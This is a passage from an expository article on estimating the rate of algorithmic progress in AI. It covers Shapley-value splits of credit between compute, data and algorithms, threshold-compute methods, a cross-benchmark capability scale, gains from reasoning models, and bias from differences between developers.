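Compute adds 3 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5, or 75% of the total gain of 6. The method adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5, or 25%. Their separate effects add up to only 3. The other 3 comes from combining them, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. That equal split is a convention that no measurement could prove wrong.

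Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, mention a real case of this kind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and improved it with modern techniques, some of which cut its errors by more than half with no extra compute or data. But a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, did badly when limited to the 1989 network's compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains from better algorithms in language models grow with compute.

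*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from those experiments that algorithms should not be modeled as a simple multiplier on compute. It considers an alternative model in which capability eventually stops rising if compute stays fixed, however good the algorithms become. It also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, in which case the two factors are not independent. A Shapley calculation gives algorithms full credit for what they add, even if growing compute led researchers to look for them.

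The shares also depend on how finely the factors are divided. Suppose that "more compute" in the second example consists of more chips and more electricity, and that neither helps without the other. The three factors can now be added in six orders. The method adds 3 in the two orders where it comes last and nothing in the other four, so its share falls from 25% to 17% even though the method itself hasn't changed.

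### Credit and counterfactuals

Shapley values divide the credit for an improvement that has already happened. They do not measure what would have happened if someone had found an idea earlier, or if no one had found it.

The Shapley calculation can't estimate the effect of finding an idea earlier, because it includes neither a schedule for compute nor a date by which others would have found the idea anyway. In the second example, the method gets a quarter of the credit, but finding it at the old level of compute would not have raised capability until more compute arrived. Without the method, half of the gain would be missing, and without the extra compute, all of it would be. In the first example, better algorithms raise capability immediately at the old level of compute, and that gain of 3.69 is larger than their Shapley value of 2.58.

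People who share out credit sometimes prefer Shapley values for this reason. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay by Nuño Sempere, considers two donors whose money is jointly needed for a project worth 15 units of good. If either donor withdrew, all 15 units would be lost, so counting what each one made possible gives a total of 30. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so removing just one of them would have made little difference, yet the Shapley value gives each half the credit. That is a reasonable way to share the honour, but it would be a poor estimate of how long the world would have waited for calculus without Newton.

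Researchers also use Shapley values to explain which inputs influenced a machine-learning model's prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds a similar mismatch there between the mathematical problem these values solve and the questions people use them to answer. It advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

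### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu were the first to divide progress in AI this way. They studied ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, using a dataset that they built up from 124 image-recognition models. Their measure of performance was accuracy, the fraction of test images for which a model's first guess is right. Their fitted equation is

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

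c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

d = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data).

Compute and data are multiples of the amounts used for AlexNet, a 2012 model. For AlexNet, the year terms and logarithms are zero, so the equation predicts an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. Its actual accuracy was about 63%.

Because the two terms multiply, accuracy can't exceed either one. With AlexNet's data and 2012 methods, even unlimited compute would raise predicted accuracy only to 86%. The value of extra compute therefore depends on the data and the date, and the coefficients alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

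Doubling compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107, to c, and a year of better methods adds 0.159. Better methods therefore halve the compute needed to reach a given c every 0.67 years, or about eight months. Averaging over resamples of the data, Erdil and Besiroglu got a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

For the shares, they took pairs of well-known models and changed the date, the compute and the data from the earlier model's values to the later one's, in all six possible orders. These are some of the results:

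| Earlier and later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Across all the pairs, algorithms get about 25% to 70% of the credit and compute about 30% to 55%. Data gets roughly 10% to 30% in the pairs where the amount of data increased. Epoch AI summarizes the result as about 45% each for compute and algorithms and 10% for data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

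When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of accuracy p, most shares moved by only a percentage point or two. The uncertainty in the fit is a bigger problem. The paper gives a single value for each share, although its halving time could be anywhere from under four months to over two years, and a longer halving time would give algorithms less of the credit.

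The fit attributes most of the algorithmic progress to better use of compute, which gets 4 to 11 times as much credit as better use of data. For language models, Ho and colleagues instead attributed nearly all algorithmic progress to better use of data.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same method to their preferred equation, model 7. Both versions of their paper include the resulting shares. "Scaling" in this table adds together the credit for more parameters and for more training text:

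| Earlier and later model | Version | More parameters | More text | Scaling | Algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | Preprint | 12.7% | 46.5% | 59% | 41% |
| | NeurIPS | 16.9% | 40.4% | 57% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | Preprint | 48.6% | 32.4% | 81% | 19% |
| | NeurIPS | 50.2% | 26.0% | 76% | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | Preprint | 48.7% | 46.3% | 95% | 5% |
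| | NeurIPS | 56.8% | 38.2% | 95% | 5% |

An RNN is a recurrent network, and an LSTM is an improved kind of RNN. The 2018 transformer is an early model of the same type as GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

Both versions summarize the results as 60% to 95% of the gains coming from scaling and 5% to 40% from algorithms. These ranges show the spread between different pairs of models, not margins of error. The share from algorithms is highest for the step from an RNN to an LSTM and lowest for the step from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. In the later version, the RNN-to-LSTM figure is above the stated 40% maximum.

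The NeurIPS version adds a warning that the shares are based on point estimates and are "meant for illustrative purposes only". It also drops the column for better use of parameters, because its values were almost always zero. In the preprint, better use of parameters received 2.1% of the credit for progress between the RNN and GPT-3, and better use of text received 16.8%.

More seriously, nobody has trained most of the combinations that the calculation compares. To divide the credit for the improvement from the RNN to GPT-3, it needs the loss of a model with 2012 methods but GPT-3's parameters and text, and the loss of a modern model as small as the RNN. The fitted equation estimates both, but it assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If modern methods do little for tiny models, as in the second worked example, the true shares differ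 from the calculated ones.

In some fields, researchers can measure the mixed combinations directly. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 study of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. For that study, Johannes Fichte and colleagues ran modern solvers on computers from about 1999 and early-2000s solvers on modern computers, and the two combinations solved a similar number of problems. Two factors with equal effects on their own have equal Shapley values, whatever they achieve together, so better programs and better computers would each get about half the credit.

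### The split by logarithms

For 2014 to 2023, the split by logarithms starts from the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 4.34 powers of ten. Ho and colleagues give inconsistent numbers for the growth in physical compute. They write that it doubled roughly every six months, which over nine years is 18 doublings, or about 260,000-fold. In the same passage they write that it grew about a million-fold, and a figure in the paper shows 17 million-fold.

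| Growth in physical compute, 2014–2023 | Powers of ten | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000-fold (doubling every six months) | 5.42 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 million-fold (text) | 6.00 | 58% | 42% |
| 17 million-fold (figure) | 7.23 | 62% | 38% |

The paper states that slightly under two-thirds of the growth came from physical compute, which fits the figure better than the text. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Ho and colleagues say algorithms contributed roughly half as much as compute, which would make the algorithms' share about a third.

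The halving time affects the split more than any of this. The paper's 90% interval for it across equations runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. With million-fold growth in compute, algorithms would get 76% of the credit at the short end of that interval and 19% at the long end.

More recent growth rates give a similar split. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, algorithmic efficiency has grown twofold to sixfold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms would supply 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute.

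These shares are mostly higher than the Shapley shares for language models, but the two calculations divide different things. The logarithmic split uses long-run trends to divide the growth in effective compute. The Shapley table divides the fall in predicted perplexity from one particular model to another, and several of those models were unusually large for their time.

### Why the algorithmic share fell after 2018

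In the later version of the table, algorithms get 33% of the credit for the improvement from the 2012 RNN to GPT-2, but only 5% for the improvement from the 2018 transformer to GPT-2. The drop could look like a slowdown in research.

Algorithms' share of the credit can fall even when algorithmic progress doesn't slow down. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold every year. If compute doubles each year, algorithms supply 60% of the growth in effective compute. If compute then starts to grow tenfold a year, their share drops to 31%, even though algorithmic efficiency is growing as fast as before.

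Ho and colleagues think something like this happened. Compute grew sharply around 2018 and 2019, when developers began building much larger language models, then returned to its earlier pace of growth. They considered two other explanations, that the transformer was a pivotal invention followed by smaller advances, and that algorithmic innovation was slowing down in general. Either would mean slower algorithmic progress after 2018, but the estimated rate was slightly faster.

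The Shapley table can't show which of these explanations is right. Because model 7 assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, any fall in the algorithmic share must come from the other inputs or from the length of time between the two models. Methods had about a year to improve between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2, while models became much larger. For the longer step from the same transformer to Gopher, the algorithmic share is 13%. The ImageNet equation also assumes a constant rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their data are too poor to show whether it was constant.

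### Models from 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found the same pattern in newer models. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They related the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Their equation adds the effects of these three factors, so the order in which the factors change doesn't affect how much credit each one gets.

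The log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Greater compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the total increase. Methods that spread across the field contributed +0.7, and differences between the two developers contributed +0.3. The remaining −1.3 reflects how GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B each performed relative to their own developers' other models.

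Even so, shared methods reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold in just over a year and a half, faster than the eight-month estimate. But compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 81% of the combined growth and shared methods for 19%.

That 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the growth in compute at the frontier. It starts from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, during the same period. It ends with GPT-4.5, whose estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from an outside website and is roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's public data. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's estimates, compute was still the main source of improvement at the frontier.

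For the best model at each date, the share of performance attributed to scaling rose from 77% to 88% on MMLU-Pro but fell from 75% to 73% on a test of difficult mathematics problems.

The same paper also uses Shapley values to divide up the variation in scores between models. Compute explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models, and shared algorithmic progress explains between 3% and 10%, depending on which models the sample includes. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained. Models released in the same period get the same credit for shared progress, so it can't explain any of the differences between them, and its small share doesn't mean that algorithms improved slowly. Their compute varies widely. Across the sample, models at the 95th percentile used more than 1,300 times as much as those at the 5th.

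## Tracking the least compute that reaches a given benchmark score

The eight-month estimate and the Shapley shares both depend on an equation fitted to many models at once. A more direct method starts with the first model to reach a chosen benchmark score, then adds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did. When the logarithm of these models' compute is plotted against release date, the slope of the best-fitting line gives the rate of algorithmic progress. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year and halves every 3.6/s months.

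Benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, which pre-training loss doesn't measure. Most estimates made this way show faster progress than the loss-based one, with the compute needed to reach a given score falling by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition. Their threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet: for 79.1% of ImageNet's test photographs, the right label was among the network's first five guesses. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each did as well as AlexNet. The training compute was the number of operations per photograph, times the number of photographs, times the number of passes over them. These networks set records:

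| Network | Reduction in passes over the data | Reduction in compute per pass | Total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet per pass through the training data, but it needed only an eleventh as many passes to match AlexNet's score. By 2019, the compute needed to reach that score had fallen 44-fold, which Hernandez and Brown report as a halving every 16 months.

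The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and the figure would be 30 if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the step size during training. This made little difference to the networks' final accuracy, but it often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold because the networks reached AlexNet's accuracy earlier in training.

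The method also measures progress only after some model has reached the score. No system had matched AlexNet's accuracy before AlexNet, and scaling up earlier methods to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the factor of 44 may greatly understate the progress in image recognition over the period.

### Why the choice of score matters

Erdil and Besiroglu criticized the method in their study of ImageNet because the measured rate of progress depends on the score chosen. Old methods can reach an easy score with moderately more compute, so newer methods don't save much. For a hard score, old methods may need a vast amount of compute or never reach it, so almost any later model looks like a huge improvement.

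Their fitted equation implies that, with 2012 methods and AlexNet's training data, reaching 80% accuracy would take about 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, and reaching 84% would take about 450 million times. The equation has an accuracy ceiling of 86%, so no amount of compute would be enough for 88%.

They also estimated the halving time at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. It was 7.7 months at 60%, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. The longest halving time is more than ten times the shortest. A halving time of 7.7 months is a 2.9-fold gain each year, while one of 0.67 months is a gain of about 250,000-fold.

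Nearly all of this variation comes from scores close to the limit of what the older methods could do. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time changes by only a month. Similarly, when Hernandez and Brown repeated their calculation at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, they got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. The choice of score is therefore a serious problem mainly when that score was a record at the start of the period. Studies of recent language models usually start from such a record.

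### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Aaron Scher used the method on language models released between March 2023 and September 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, and scores from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. Scher then fitted a separate line for models scoring at least 5 on the index, for those scoring at least 10, and so on in steps of five. These are most of the results:

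| Score of at least | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
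| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |

The median across all the lines is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year, or a halving time of about three months. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the lines that seemed more reliable and none to those for scores of 50 and above. This weighted average is a 57-fold fall each year (rounded to 60 in the title), or a halving time of two months.

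The weighted average of 57-fold depends heavily on the line for scores of at least 45. Without that line, the average would drop to about 25-fold, while the median would stay at 16-fold. The line covers less than seven months, so converting its drop in compute to a yearly rate magnifies the drop. It starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored at least 45 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, took far less compute. Scher points out that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week.

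The lines for low scores start too high and fall too steeply, and Scher gave them less weight. GPT-4 is the first model on all of them, because the data include no weaker early models with both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-4 scored 21.5, so OpenAI used much more compute than a score of 5 or 10 required.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and did better on the index. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or 47-fold a year at the same rate. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text on the index's questions. Scher also found that the two models were about equally capable before post-training.

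Scher calls this "catch-up" progress. It measures how soon a developer can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which affects how widely dangerous capabilities spread. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers there have no stronger model to learn from. Drawing on other studies as well, Scher guesses in MIRI's post that overall catch-up progress is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

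A commenter objected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which many people believe used compute inefficiently. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the change was large for removing only two models.

The same reader's other main objection was that the results varied too much for the method to be sound. It gives rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year for neighbouring scores, and over 10¹⁶-fold when the data include compute estimates that Epoch AI marks as less certain. Scher replied that the spread is a reason not to trust any particular number, but that most of the results were still well above the threefold rate Scher had previously believed. This is a fair reply if the errors are random, but not if they all go in the same direction.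 The reader suggested several possible causes of such one-sided errors: developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and later models are more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

In practice, Scher and the reader made fairly similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, reached a score of 65 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that the least compute needed for that score would fall 20-fold in the following year. The reader forecast a 13-fold fall, but added that this would overstate real catch-up progress.

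### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The researchers had 1,324 scores and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D)),

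where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet equation. C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. To fix the units, the researchers set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, so the formula predicts a score of 83% on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

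Two models can now be compared even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark. The researchers then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability rises with the log of compute, ln F, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, k ln F can fall by Δb with no loss of capability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

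k is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the algorithms' gains to compute. The estimate of k is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. To avoid this, the researchers estimated k within families of models that a developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Any difference in capability within such a family should come from compute. They had enough data for three families from Meta, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability, and going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's with compute alone would take about 500 times as much.

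With k known, b for any other model is C − k ln F. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

a year, or about 6. The result fits well with other figures. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 for compute to explain. That corresponds to compute growing by e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.5-fold a year, close to its actual growth.

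When the researchers instead drew a line through all the models with compute estimates, k rose to 0.22 and the rate fell to 2.7 times a year. The size of this change shows how much it can matter when a study doesn't separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

Using a single family has its own problem, since the answer depends on which one:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
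| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute explains less of the improvement in capability, so b has to rise faster. Each unit of b also corresponds to more compute, because Δb is divided by a smaller number. A drop in k from 0.20 to 0.12 is therefore enough to raise the rate from 4-fold to 20-fold. The researchers don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low k, and they trust that result less than the others.

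Other choices gave a similar range. Including distilled models lowered the central estimate to about 5-fold a year. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, raised it to about 9-fold. The researchers also applied Scher's method to their scale, drawing lines through models within narrow ranges of capability. The rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

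They put that last analysis in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher disagrees, arguing that it draws on more models than the main analysis, in which k comes from only 12. Both methods have too little data. One unusual model or bad compute estimate can skew Scher's result, while the main analysis relies on k being the same for every developer and at every scale, which the LLaMA results give some reason to doubt.

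Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026 to better estimate the index's uncertainty. Better capability scores would still leave too few model families with known compute.

### Time horizons and a comparison with GPT-3

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a similar approach but measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454, so doubling it took about 4.6 times the compute. From this, they calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the actual rise in time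 horizons, and divided out the growth in training compute. They estimated that algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

Whitfill and colleagues also corrected for Meta's having trained the larger Llama 3.1 models on the same text as the smaller ones, so that the extra compute went entirely into parameters. They replaced each model's actual compute with the amount that a model with a good balance of parameters and training data would need for the same predicted loss. The points then fell closer to a straight line, though the slope still comes from only two model families.

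Another approach is to hold compute constant and measure how much results have improved. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The two took about the same compute to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, so the same compute can train it on far more text.

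The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To convert the difference in scores into compute, Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models that don't reason at length, and got a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the roughly five years between the two models, that compounds to about 40- to 4,000-fold. The comparison is easy to understand and covers a longer period than Scher's, but it involves only one pair of models and one benchmark. It also compares a model that reasons before answering with one that doesn't.

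### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement.

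Researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the model that o1 probably came from, would have needed to match o1. It would have needed about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and around 10 times as much on two mathematics benchmarks. A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with individual results between 1 and 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

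Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from that of the extra thinking. Each contributed about equally, which for a total gain of 10 means a factor of about 3 each. With extended thinking, the model produced 10 to 20 times as much text. The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed that the better performance of reasoning models comes "at a steep cost every time the AI system is deployed". A measure that counts only training compute leaves out the compute used for thinking. Scher considers this a minor problem, because using a model for a single dangerous task, such as writing a piece of attack software, costs little compared with what many attackers could afford.

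The gain also depends on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and progress was slight on writing fiction and on guessing where a photograph was taken. Gains tend to be largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, because automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

Reasoning can greatly affect estimates that cover a short period. Suppose that pre-training methods improve 2.8-fold a year and that reasoning adds a single 10-fold gain during a two-year period. The reasoning gain averages √10, or about 3.2-fold, a year over that period, so the measured rate is about 9-fold a year. The rate would drop back to 2.8-fold afterwards unless post-training kept improving at the same pace.

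GPT-5 is an extreme case. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, that difference is equivalent to at least a 28-fold increase in compute, and the two models came out a little over five months apart.

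### Why these rates are higher than the loss-based one

Ho reviewed most of these estimates in February 2026. His best guess, counting all training compute and including post-training, is that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this guess might change from day to day. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list had no newer estimate of the overall rate.

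| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | 6.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Ho's best guess | Judgment | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
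| Scher's overall guess | Judgment | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.8 months |

All of these ranges overlap, so none of the benchmark estimates strictly contradicts the loss-based one. But most of the benchmark estimates have higher central values, for several likely reasons.

One possible reason these estimates are higher is that they cover a later period, when progress may have been faster. The Rosetta Stone paper detected a change in the growth of frontier capability in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, algorithmic progress would have risen from about 2-fold a year to about 13-fold. The acceleration is uncertain, though, because the paper's method also detected one 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none.

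Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also reports faster progress on three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, which uses unusual machine-learning tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

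This pattern suggests that some of the measured progress comes from training aimed at the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools, which almost nobody was training models to do in 2023. An older model can therefore score badly because it wasn't trained for such tasks, and a newer one can match its score with much less compute without being better in general. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about the fast estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

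Distillation also raises the catch-up rate. Scher deliberately includes distilled models because later developers can use earlier models this way. The main Rosetta Stone estimate and the loss-based estimate both exclude them. The Rosetta Stone estimate is still 6-fold, so distillation can't explain the whole difference, although developers often don't disclose whether they used it.

The rest may come from having so few data points. A method that keeps only the models with the least compute will tend to pick those whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated. Scher's first attempt gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, but Scher then found that the compute estimates for a couple of the record-setting models were wrong. Short gaps between models can produce even more extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute.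 If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

Prices give a partial check because they include the cost of the extra text that reasoning models produce. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, even with cheaper chips and more competition. Training a model and running it have different costs, but Scher, too, takes the slower fall in prices as a small reason to expect a rate below 20- to 60-fold a year.

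## Whether the measured rate reflects algorithms: differences between laboratories and better data

Nearly all the rates so far come from comparing models that different developers trained in different years. Some of the measured saving in compute may therefore come from differences between developers or from better training text, rather than from better algorithms.

### Developers who know how good their methods are

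In their equation, Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill points out that this would mean Anthropic couldn't have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI better ones than university researchers. Such differences would add only noise if they were unrelated to how much text and compute each developer used. But developers choose how much to use after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in small experiments.

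To work out the effect, Whitfill reduces the scaling law to its data term. Let g be the yearly growth rate of data efficiency and b the exponent on data. Then

ln L = ln B − b ln D − bg(Y − Y₀) − bε.

The new term, ε, is the part of a developer's quality that the year doesn't predict. It is positive for a developer with better methods than were typical at the time. Ho and colleagues' regression has no such term, because nobody outside a developer can observe it.

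If better developers also train on more text, the regression attributes the effect of their skill to the text, so its estimate of b is too high. Because datasets have grown over the years, an inflated b also attributes too much of the improvement over time to that growth and too little to better methods, which makes the estimate of bg too low. Dividing bg by b then gives an estimated rate of progress, g, that is too low. If better developers use less text, both errors reverse and the estimate of g is too high.

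The size of the error depends on three quantities. Let s be the yearly growth in ln D, V the variance of ln D around that trend, and c the covariance of ln D with ε. Rearranging Whitfill's result, the estimate of g from a large sample is

(gV − sc) / (V + c),

provided that V + c is positive. With a true g of 0.45 and an s of 0.5, for instance, the estimate is 0.26 if c is a quarter of V, and 0.77 if c is minus a quarter of V. In both cases the regression gets the total yearly fall in ln L right, at b(g + s). It only divides that fall wrongly between more text and better methods.

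The value of c could plausibly be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make c positive. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for more data, which would make c negative.

Whitfill also ran a simulation with artificial losses but the real publication years and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The true growth rate was 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found for data. The regression gave an average of 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and ln D was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

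The true doubling time for data efficiency in the simulation was 18 months, but the regression gave 50 months in one case and 9 in the other. Ho and colleagues' preprint also implies about 9 months, so a true figure of 18 months might have produced similar data if better developers had used less text. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ. The simulation simply assumed that the standard deviation of ε was half the average progress since the reference date.

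### Could the rate be nine times too high?

Whitfill checks the exponent on data for signs of the bias. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of around 0.37 in experiments that used the same algorithms throughout, so selection could not have affected the result. Ho and colleagues' estimate from published models is about 0.04. The regression would give too low an exponent if better developers used less text. Because the growth rate g is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make g about nine times lower.

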